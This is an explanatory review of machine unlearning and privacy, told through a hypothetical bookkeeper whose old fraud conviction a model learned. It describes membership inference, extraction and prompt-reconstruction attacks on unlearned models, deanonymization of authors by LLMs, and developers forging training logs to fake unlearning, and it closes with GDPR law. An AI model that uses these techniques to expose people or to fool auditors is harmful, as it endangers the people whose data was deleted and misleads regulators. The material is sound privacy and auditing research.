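|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 700 | 50 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 140 | 90 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 99 | 12% |

Marrendal hopes for the opposite result, that the test won't flag her article. But this test misses 98.6% of the records a model was trained on. If she thought there was a 50% chance that the model had trained on the article, a negative result should lower her estimate only to 49.7%.

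### Results on large language models

Some early tests for whether a text was in a large language model's training data seemed to work well, scoring about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. The score is the probability that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. But researchers had often taken the outside texts from after the model's training cutoff, so a test could succeed by detecting newer material. In fairer comparisons, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the tests often did barely better than guessing.

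Researchers had mostly avoided the expense of training reference models, the comparison models that LiRA relies on. It was therefore unclear whether their tests were too weak or whether membership inference works poorly on large language models in general. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. When each model made one pass through the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size, the best score was 0.699 and the largest model's was 0.553. One model reached 0.753 after a single pass through about a seventh of the recommended text. Repetition also made detection easier. Ten passes through the data raised the score for a model with 140 million weights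 from 0.573 to 0.797.

Longer texts and texts from late in training were easier to detect, so a short newspaper article that the model trained on once, early in a long run, would be especially hard to detect. For many individual texts, the verdict was close to chance and could change with the order of the training data. Nobody is likely to train 128 copies of a commercial model to settle one person's request. Researchers are still trying to make the comparisons fairer. The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, controls for differences between the two groups of texts other than whether the model trained on them.

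### Whether the record was used and whether the model knows the fact

A model can show signs of having trained on a text even when it is very unlikely to repeat it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

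Conversely, a membership test could correctly show that the model was not trained on the newspaper article, even though the model had learned of the conviction from a forum thread. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text.

Copies also make each other harder to detect, because removing one changes the model very little. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) studied this in image classifiers. For the five images most affected by duplicates, removing one or two near-copies from the training data raised a membership test's advantage over guessing by an average of 42 percentage points. Membership tests on a single page may therefore work worst for facts that many pages repeat, which may also be the facts a model knows best.

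Membership inference can help show whether a company used a document. Marrendal wants to know whether information about the conviction remains in the model, so probes and repeated questions are closer to what she needs, though they have problems with guessing.

### Auditing an unlearned model

An ordinary membership test compares models trained on a record with models that weren't. A test of unlearning should instead compare models that were trained on the record and then unlearned it with models that were never trained on it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the membership test LiRA in this way. If the test does no better than chance, the unlearning has succeeded as far as that test can detect.

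Most earlier audits applied the same decision rule to every record, which takes less computation than the adapted LiRA test, which uses a separate rule for each record. To compare the two tests, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, producing 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the single-rule test's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting. The LiRA test was generally more accurate, and under it many methods gave much less protection than they had seemed to, or none. Experiments with the language model PaLM 2 found a similar gap between the tests.

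Choosing records at random also makes unlearning look safer than it is, because most records are hard to detect even without unlearning. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, tested the most vulnerable ones instead. After a language model had unlearned selected seven-token sequences through a form of gradient ascent, their test detected up to 54% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. An article that is the only source for a conviction may be more like these sequences than like a typical web page.

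Naderloui and colleagues also point out that hiding a deletion is different from matching a retrained model. An attacker who can query the unlearned model and train similar models for comparison may be able to tell whether it was once trained on a record. But checking whether it responds to the record as a retrained model would also requires retrained models. Naderloui and colleagues assume that an honest developer runs this check, which doesn't help someone who doubts the developer's honesty.

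### What a negative result says about one person

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) argues that privacy tests need the same validation as medical tests. Suppose a test falsely flags 0.1% of records. An auditor who runs it on 1,000 training records will get about one flag even when the model leaks nothing, so three or four flags wouldn't look suspicious. The test could miss leaks that affect several people and still give a reassuring overall result.

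They describe a case much like Marrendal's, in which a company tests its model on many records, finds no significant leakage and releases it, and one person then asks for erasure. The overall result is weak evidence about that person's records, and if the company has deleted its training data, nobody can repeat the comparison with and without them. The company may therefore have to keep a copy of the data for a while to show that the model has forgotten it, although Marrendal could supply the article herself.

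Repeating an attack gives an auditor more evidence, but ruling out a small risk takes many attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all failing, and both limits apply only to the attack tested, not to a better one.

Brännvall and colleagues want auditors to first try each test on cases where they already know the answer. A developer could add invented bookkeepers with invented crimes to the training data, then make the model unlearn only some of them. If the auditor's test couldn't find the crimes still in the model, its failure to find Marrendal's conviction would be little evidence that the conviction was gone. The developer would have to add these people before training, so this wouldn't help with existing models.

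### Why the weights can't prove what happened

Even with full access to the weights, an outsider can't determine which documents a developer used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different training data can lead to the same model, because each training step depends only on a batch's average gradient. Suppose the article about Marrendal has the gradient (3, 1) and a recipe in the same batch has the gradient (1, 3). Their average is (2, 2). Two other documents with gradients of (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same average, so they would change the weights in the same way.

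A developer could therefore replace the article and the recipe with those two documents in its records and claim that it had never used the article. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that such substitutions exist for ordinary batch training under realistic assumptions about the data, and they demonstrate forging on standard models and datasets. If unlearning only means having weights that other data could have produced, a developer can satisfy the definition without changing the model.

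Detailed training records don't let an outsider verify that a fact is gone. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer logs the weights at intermediate points, the batches and the training settings. A verifier reruns some of the steps and checks that they lead to nearly the same weights. The scheme was meant to catch people who steal a finished model and have no training log. A developer who wants to fake unlearning already has a genuine log and only needs to replace the batches that contained the article with others that lead to nearly the same weights. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the verifier must allow for small rounding differences between computers.

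Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the process of unlearning, because the weights alone can't prove it. This is right for claims about records, but it matters less for claims about facts. A model that keeps answering "fraud" when someone asks about Marrendal still reveals the fact, even if a forged log records its erasure. The weights can therefore show that a developer's claim of erasure is false.

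Forgery may also be harder for a rare fact, because the substitute documents would have to make "fraud" more likely after Marrendal's name, and perhaps nothing else in the data does that. But one article has little effect on the average of a large batch, so the mismatch might be small enough for the verifier to accept. Thudi and colleagues focus on classifiers, so it is unclear how this would work for a large language model.

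### The cost of proving the process

Logs for large models would be enormous. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 1.4 petabytes, and rerunning every step would take about as much computation as the original training. Checking a random sample of steps would take less, but it is unlikely to help Marrendal. If her article appeared in one batch out of 100,000, a verifier who reran 1,000 random steps would have a 1% chance of checking the step that used it.

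Thudi and colleagues suggest using verifiable computation. A developer would use cryptography to prove that it had run a particular program on particular data, and the verifier could check the proof without repeating the run. The developer would first have to commit to its dataset, for example by publishing a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a document. Producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for a computation as large as pretraining. Sharded training would reduce the computing needed to handle a deletion request, because the proof would only have to cover the retrained shard.

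A valid proof could show that the developer left out the newspaper article, but the forum thread might still be in the data. Marrendal would gain more from the commitment to a dataset, because an independent auditor could search that dataset for her name.

### How a deletion can expose someone

Anyone with access to a model before and after a deletion can look for what changed. Suppose the old version gives "fraud" a probability of 40% after a question about Marrendal's past and the new version gives it 2%, while the answers about other bookkeepers stay the same. The comparison reveals both the conviction and her attempt to hide it. Qian and colleagues list several attacks of this kind, some of which need only the two models' final answers.

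An attacker who has the weights from before and after a deletion may be able to reconstruct the deleted data. Gradient ascent moves the weights in a direction that depends on the deleted text, so the attacker can search for text whose gradient matches the difference between the two versions. A developer could probably make this harder by handling many deletion requests in one update, which would mix their effects. If a model's weights are public, people can already get a deleted fact, such as a conviction, from the old version, but comparing it with the new version helps them find that fact.

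Deletion can also affect the privacy of people who didn't ask for it. Carlini and colleagues used LiRA, a test of whether an image was in a model's training data, to find the 5,000 most exposed images in a set of 50,000. They then removed those images and trained new models on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the test had detected 1.5% of the training images before the removal. The researchers expected this to fall to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%. Removing 5,000 random images instead had almost no effect.

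In the privacy onion effect, removing one layer of unusual records exposes another. An image became unusual once the few stranger images it resembled were removed. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the test's success rate on another image from 66% to 81%. If the same happens with text, one convicted bookkeeper's successful deletion request could make another's record easier to detect. Someone might even request deletions to expose another person's record.

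The new models in this experiment were trained without the removed images, so exact unlearning doesn't prevent the effect. Approximate unlearning can also expose other people's data. In their 2024 audit, Hayes and colleagues found that two leading methods increased leakage for more than half of the records the models were supposed to keep.

### Reconstructing the forgotten questions

Attacks that try to recover deleted answers usually assume that the attacker already knows which question to ask. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also find the forgotten questions, using only a chat window and examples of questions the model still answers.

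Their method turns each of those questions into a template, such as "Where was X born?", fills in the names that appear in the examples, and looks for unusual refusals. TOFU, the benchmark with invented authors, has 223 names and 3,606 templates, which make 804,138 possible questions. The method asks at most 5,000 of them. After each reply, it updates its estimates of which names and templates are most revealing and uses them to choose the next question. After choosing a name, it tries that name in all the templates and lists the questions that the model refuses.

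When the model had unlearned one author or one pair of related entities, the method identified the target in every run, across three benchmarks, three models and three unlearning methods. The table shows how well the method reconstructed the unlearned questions, averaged over the benchmarks. Another model judged whether the reconstructed questions covered the same topics as the real ones. DPO trains a model to favour refusals over the unlearned answers, and LUNAR moves activations towards those the model produces when it can't answer a question.

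| Unlearning method | Forgotten questions found | Reconstructed questions that were correct | Overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96.6% | 58.6% | 22.7% |
| NPO | 94.3% | 53.0% | 4.1% |
| LUNAR | 78.0% | 79.9% | 12.4% |

NPO was the best at hiding the answers, but the attack still found almost all of the questions. On one benchmark, the model's replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers, so a test that looks only at answers would have given it a perfect score, yet the attack found 96.1% of the questions.

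The experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. The questions the model still answered had the same form as the forgotten ones, and most tests involved only one forgotten target. A commercial chatbot refuses questions for many other reasons, which would produce more false leads.

The method is still worrying for Marrendal, because a model's refusal to answer a question can reveal most of the secret. If the model answers an employer's questions about her job but refuses to say what crime she committed, the employer can infer that she committed one. That refusal is also the easiest way for Marrendal to check that the developer has acted on her request. A model that responded as if it had never seen the article would protect her better, but she would find it much harder to confirm that anything had changed.

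## Whether a deleted fact can be worked out from what remains

Suppose Marrendal wants her workplace removed from the model, perhaps because someone is harassing her. The developer deletes every trace of the link between her name and her employer, Tarn & Holloway, and no probe, relearning test or repeated question recovers it. But the model can still give her town, her job and the names of two colleagues, and anyone who combines these facts can name the firm.

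### From two colleagues to an employer

Say that Marrendal lives in a town called Harnwick, where 40 employers have a bookkeeper. Knowing only her town and job, someone would give Tarn & Holloway a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%. The model also knows that Owen Pell is her colleague and that he drives for Tarn & Holloway. The word "colleague" may be loose or out of date, so suppose that such a person shares her employer 80% of the time and otherwise works for one of the other 39 at random. Pell then raises the chance to 80%. If a second colleague, Ruth Byrne, works for the same firm and provides independent evidence, it becomes

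0.8² / [0.8² + 39 × (0.2/39)²] ≈ 99.8%

Nobody asked the developer to remove any of these facts. A model retrained without the documents that name Marrendal's employer would still hold them, so the unlearned model could match this retrained reference perfectly. Whether the unlearned model meets the standard of erasure depends on what the person guessing her employer already knows. The model gives a large advantage to someone who knows nothing about Marrendal, but none to someone who already knows her colleagues and where they work.

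Models may not infer implied facts themselves. *Behemoth* (2026) describes models trained on facts of the form "Mary works at Acme Corp", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". A model could have saved a lot of storage by inferring where people lived from where they worked. But the model could accurately learn the facts about only about 80,000 people, a third fewer than when the implied facts were left out, so it was probably storing many of the implied facts separately. A developer who wants to delete an implied fact therefore has to remove the stored copy and also deal with the facts that imply it. Even if the model doesn't combine those facts when it answers directly, a user can, and so can a model that reasons step by step before it answers.

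### Removing one family relation

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, say that a model has deeply unlearned a fact when that fact can no longer be deduced from the facts the model retains. They invented 100 people with 400 family relations and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules that connect the relations. For example, if Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and Wyatt Ross's father is also Xavier Ross, then Wyatt is Camila's child. Deep unlearning has to block every such deduction, which can mean removing more than ten facts. There is usually more than one minimal set of facts whose removal would be enough, and for more than half of the facts to be unlearned, the researchers found between 6 and 17 such sets.

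The researchers fine-tuned four language models on this data and tried to remove 55 family relations, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. No method removed at least 80% of a minimal set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts. Removing only the target fact was easy and did little damage.

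However, the researchers gave each method only the target fact and made the unlearning stronger until the supporting facts disappeared as a side effect. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer identified and deliberately removed the supporting facts. The rules also treat likely conclusions as certain. For example, Wyatt could be Camila's stepson rather than her son.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) allow for uncertainty in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They trained two models to forget 200 real-world facts each, then collected the related facts that the models still asserted. A stronger model rated how well these supported each deleted fact. In most cases, taking the related facts into account lowered the measured forgetting by at least 20%. In one test of NPO, the forgetting score fell from 0.389 to 0.244, where 1 means that nothing still supports the deleted facts.

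In one case, the deleted fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The rating model inferred it from the firm's connection with Brookfield Office Properties, which owns the building. This is weak evidence of a leak, because the rating model was given the deleted fact and only had to judge the support for it. Someone who didn't already suspect B+H would have found the architect much harder to identify.

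### Choosing which neighbouring facts to delete

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to delete as few supporting facts as possible. They treat facts as links between people, places and organisations, and look for the routes that connect the two ends of the deleted fact. They weight each link by the model's confidence in it, then choose the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route (a minimum cut).

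Two routes lead from Marrendal to Tarn & Holloway, and the model might have these levels of confidence in each link:

| Route | Colleague of Marrendal | Works for Tarn & Holloway |
|---|---|---|
| Owen Pell | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ruth Byrne | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The cut with the lowest total weight, 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, deletes Pell's employer and Marrendal's connection to Byrne. The model therefore forgets where Pell works, although he didn't ask for anything to be deleted. Deleting Marrendal's connections to both colleagues would have a total weight of 1.5 but remove only her links to them. A developer could get this second cut by giving more weight to facts about other people's jobs.

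Wang and colleagues tested the method on relations between Harry Potter characters. For each model, they chose the 100 relations with the most supporting routes. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term. A route score of 0 means the supporting routes are as strong as before, and 1 means all are broken.

| Model | Facts deleted | Route score | Neighbouring facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
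| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut was nearly as effective as deleting all the supporting facts and did far less damage. On Gemma, it left much of the support in place. Deleting all the supporting facts from Gemma using NPO without a retain term was even worse, because it reduced the model's scores for neighbouring facts and reasoning to zero.

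The method became less effective as the number of deletions grew. On Qwen, the average route score fell from 0.99 for 50 relations to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search missed more of the routes supporting the additional relations, and the method can't cut a route it hasn't found. Marrendal has far fewer documented connections than Harry Potter, so her routes should be easier to find. But a developer who handles thousands of requests would also have to delete facts about thousands of people's colleagues, relatives and neighbours.

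### When forgetting spreads to other people

A deleted phone number seems harder to work out than a deleted employer, because other facts don't normally imply it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested whether models could forget such isolated details. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on news articles and on contact details from Enron employees' emails, which a US regulator had made public. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to only some of the details, since a real developer probably wouldn't find every document that needs removing.

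The table shows how many details the researchers recovered when they asked directly, included example answers in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on 50 examples. For the unlearned models, it covers the 20% of details that the developer listed for removal.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Reference without the contact details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
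| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

Chen and colleagues call this pattern shallow forgetting. For 15 of the 19 methods, fine-tuning recovered over 50 percentage points more than direct questions did. RMU came close to the reference, but it lowered the model's score on questions about the retained news from 27.4 to 8.4. The paper's own method pulls the model's activations back towards those of the base model, which had not yet learned the details. It kept the news score at 27.7 and reduced recovery after fine-tuning to 34.1%. Marrendal's conviction entered the model during pretraining, so no such base model exists for it.

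Unlearning also affected details that the developer had not listed, which Chen and colleagues call a ripple effect. After gradient ascent and fine-tuning, recovery was 54.3% for listed details and 54.7% for unlisted ones. The more similar an unlisted detail's training gradient was to those of the listed details, the more the model tended to forget it (a correlation of 0.73). Forgetting had almost no correlation with people's connections in the email network (about −0.05), so deleting Marrendal's details would not be especially likely to affect those of the people she works with.

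The ripple may have a simpler cause, the shared form of the Enron questions. Each asked the model for a type of detail about a named person. Yoon and colleagues had found that shared wording can matter more than shared subject when forgotten facts return. The unlearning methods may have suppressed answers to questions of that form, which would explain why unlisted details disappeared from direct answers and came back just as easily.

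The 13.1% for the reference model suggests that contact details aren't always isolated from other facts either. Llama may have seen some of these public emails in pretraining, but work email addresses also tend to follow a pattern. If a model learns that Tarn & Holloway's addresses are a first name, a dot and a surname, it can work out Marrendal's without having seen it.

Details that many people share are harder to protect. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested unlearning in models that process both images and text. On average, testers could still recover nationality in 82.7% of cases and medication in 98.7%, but ID numbers in only 30.7%. Some of this difference probably comes from guessing. Some models that no longer gave a person's attribute could still name the person when given the attribute. A developer who only asks the model about Marrendal could miss that it names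 her when asked which bookkeeper in Harnwick has a fraud conviction.

These results may also change as developers continue training. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that how much personal information a model memorizes, and how easily, changes during training.

### Working out who wrote a text

People also reveal facts about themselves in text that doesn't name them. In 2023, Staab and colleagues studied how language models infer personal attributes from online posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) credits Staab and colleagues with observing that models are a threat mainly because they are cheap, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues.

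Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify people as well as infer their attributes. They took the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A model with web search identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of its identifications were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were probably easier to identify than most, because they had never tried to hide who they were. In a more realistic test on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the model identified 9 of 33, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches.

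Unlearning could do little about this, because the model found much of what it needed on the web. Newer models can identify some authors without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020 and never published. With no web access or list of candidates, the model identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 reviews. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

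Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the model's pretraining data. Similarly, Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages but couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

This limit protects Marrendal if she has written little online. But suppose she has blogged about bookkeeping for years under her own name, and once posted anonymously about finding work after a fraud conviction. The post names nobody, so a filter for personal data would probably keep it, and a search for her name would not find it. A model that recognised her style could still connect the post to her. To prevent this, the developer might have to make the model forget the blog, which contains nothing she wants removed. Desai and colleagues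 found that a model's rating of its familiarity with someone predicts whether it can recognise their writing, so Marrendal could get a rough warning by asking the model to rate its familiarity with her.

### Facts that return through the prompt

A model can use facts in its prompt as well as those in its weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this undermines even exact unlearning. They imagine a developer who perfectly removes the concept of a tiger so that a model can't reason about tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "big" and "striped" would prevent this, but it would also stop the model from reasoning about zebras.

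The paper presents an argument without experiments, and it explicitly excludes unlearning for privacy. The argument applies only partly to Marrendal. A user who pastes the newspaper article into a chat learns nothing new, but the risk is greater when the user hasn't read the material. For example, a recruiter might upload hundreds of old press cuttings and ask for a summary of each applicant's background, or a chatbot with web search might find the forum thread that repeated the story.

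The prompt could instead contain only clues. Given the charity's list of speakers, the court calendar with the initials I.M. and Marrendal's CV, a model might suggest that she was convicted of fraud in November 2004. It would need only general knowledge, such as how initials work and why a gap in employment might follow a conviction. The model would still have that knowledge after facts about Marrendal were deleted, and removing it would make the model worse at reading any CV.

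Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of the model. A filter could stop the chatbot from repeating the forum thread, but the developer would have to keep some record of what to block.

### Removing data and limiting outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats this tension as part of a broader argument that removing data and limiting outputs are different goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

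For example, a model might be retrained without one person's records. A user then describes that person in a prompt, perhaps giving their age and address. The model combines this description with patterns it learned from data about similar people and reveals something about the person's health. The retraining worked as intended, but it didn't prevent this inference.

Another of their examples seems less worrying because it depends on a lucky guess. A model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In the health example, by contrast, the prompt and the learned patterns make one answer more likely than the others.

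Whether removal or suppression is the right goal depends on the complaint. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if someone objects to a company using their data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them from properly used data. Suppression wouldn't address that objection. If someone worries about what others will find out, removal may not help, but suppression may. Marrendal could reasonably make both complaints, and a developer would have to address each one.

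### Whether AI can infer everything from everything

Some privacy scholars fear that AI can infer any fact about a person from any data. If so, the law would have little reason to give special protection to categories such as health, because a model could infer someone's health from their shopping. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call this conclusion privacy nihilism and argue that it overestimates AI's abilities.

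They blame a practice they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers fit a complex concept to data that represents it badly or is unrelated to it. Employability could be an example, since companies already use AI to infer it from video interviews. A model can score every applicant whether or not an interview contains the information needed to judge how well someone will work.

This is a strong reply when a trait has no clear definition. It is weaker for facts such as someone's employer, a conviction or who wrote a review, because those have right answers that someone can check. Desai and colleagues' model named so many reviewers correctly that the reviews must have contained evidence of who wrote them.

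But those results don't show that inference is unlimited either, since the same models do badly with people who have published little. Once the flyer that lists Marrendal's phone number is gone, there may be nothing left to infer it from. Her employer is easy to infer from her colleagues. Her conviction is somewhere in between, because the initials in the court calendar could belong to someone else and the gap in her CV could have many causes.

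Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inferences weaken any law based only on the type of data. They prefer contextual integrity, a theory in which it also matters who shares the information and what it is used for. A charity can list Marrendal as a speaker so that people know who they will hear. If an employer infers from the same list that she has a criminal record, it is using the list for a purpose that neither she nor the charity intended. The theory can explain why this is wrong, but a developer can't use it to decide which facts to delete, because both uses depend on the same list.

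## What the law asks of a model that has learned personal data

Marrendal's claim against the developer would rest on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. Article 17 binds any "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The developer would have one month to tell her what it had done, or three if the request was complex. It would have to erase the data if one of six grounds applied, and three could fit her case. She could argue that the developer no longer needs the data or that it processed them unlawfully. She could also object to the processing, and the developer would have to show overriding reasons to continue.

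Her best argument seems to be that the processing was unlawful. Under Article 10, organisations may process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A company that copied an old court report from a newspaper's website has no obvious authorisation of this kind.

The developer could still refuse if it needed the data for freedom of expression and information, which is probably the exception it would choose. It would then have to persuade a regulator that the public needs a chatbot to provide information about a private bookkeeper's conviction from 2004. The other exceptions cover legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. The developer couldn't refuse just because changing billions of weights is difficult,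 since Article 17 has no exception for erasure that is hard or expensive. Cost and available technology matter only for a separate duty to tell other controllers about the request, which applies when a controller has made the data public.

### What Google had to remove

The right to erasure became famous through a case about search results. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the pages, because it had published them lawfully, but told Google to remove the links.

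In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller in its own right, so it may have to remove links from the results of a search for someone's name even if the linked pages are lawful. The person's rights generally outweigh the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page, unless the person has a role in public life. The Court applied the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. Article 17 of the GDPR now includes "right to be forgotten" in its title.

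The ruling gives some support to the view that silence is enough. Google had to stop showing the notices to people who searched for Costeja González by name, but it didn't have to forget them, and other search terms could still lead to them. A chatbot that declines to discuss Marrendal's conviction gives her similar protection.

The comparison has limits. Unlike Google, which controls every page of its results, a developer that has released a model's weights doesn't control what other people's copies produce. The newspaper also had its own reason to keep the notices, which were part of a public archive. Nobody consults a model's weights as the official record of a trial, so removing the conviction from them would harm the public much less than removing it from a newspaper archive.

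### Whether weights contain personal data

Article 17 applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. The Hamburg authority had argued in July 2024 that they don't. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to adopt a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland's regulator had requested, calls for a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" both that someone extracts the data directly from the model and that someone obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

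The Board didn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". A recital (an explanatory paragraph in an EU law) from the European Commission's later reform proposal summarises how the Court of Justice has used the word. According to the recital, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the risk of identification is insignificant if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so is impossible in practice, for example because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

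Suppose a model mentions fraud in one of every 10,000 answers about Marrendal's past. If 50 people a year each ask about her once, the chance that any of them sees it is about 0.5%. Someone who asks 10,000 times with a script has a 63% chance of seeing it. Such a script is cheap, so a regulator could consider it a means that people are reasonably likely to use. But the regulator would also have to check how often a model that never saw her name mentions fraud when asked about her.

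The Board expects developers to document how well their models resist extraction, membership inference and similar attacks. Tests of this resistance are more useful for measuring a model's average behaviour than for deciding one person's case. The Board also suggests letting people report personal data that a model has repeated, so that the developer can consider unlearning techniques. It says regulators may order a company to delete an entire model.

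In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that the same coded data can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether the organisation that holds it can reasonably identify the people. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. Because the Board could still identify the people, it had to tell them who might receive their comments.

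A company that downloads a model might cite this ruling and say that it can't tell whom the weights concern. This would be a poor defence against Marrendal, because output that includes her name and her crime already identifies her. The ruling matters more for clues such as the court calendar with the initials I.M., which identify her only to someone who has other information. The original developer would benefit least from the ruling, especially if it kept an archive of the training data.

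### Memorized songs and photographs

Two copyright rulings from November 2025 addressed a similar question about weights. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that their weights therefore contained copies in the legal sense, even though the text existed there only as probabilities spread over many numbers. The court also decided that the copyright exception that lets companies copy works to analyse them didn't cover this kind of lasting copy.

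A week earlier, London's High Court had ruled for the developer in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because its weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

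The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court had evidence of outputs that matched the lyrics, whereas Getty argued only that Stability had copied its pictures to make the model, not that the weights stored them. Both outcomes are compatible with the view that a model contains the works it has memorized but not the rest of the works it was trained on.

Neither court applied data protection law, but the Munich ruling undermines the Hamburg authority's argument about tokens. If weights can contain a song although no single number represents a line of it, they can also contain a sentence about Marrendal. This is harder to prove for a fact, because a model could guess "fraud". But data protection law covers information about a person in any wording, unlike copyright, which protects the wording of a text, so a developer couldn't escape Article 17 by showing that its model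 only paraphrases the newspaper article.

### The Digital Omnibus and sensitive data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. One change concerns special category data, which includes information about health, religion, ethnicity and sexual life. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies. Web text almost always contains some of it, so a strict reading of Article 9 could make most large language models unlawful, even if their developers filtered the data carefully.

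The Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, with conditions in a new Article 9(5). CED (2026), from the Council of European Dentists, quotes most of the wording. The developer must first take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, then remove any it still finds in a dataset or a model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer may leave the data in place, but must keep it from third parties and stop the model from using it to produce outputs.

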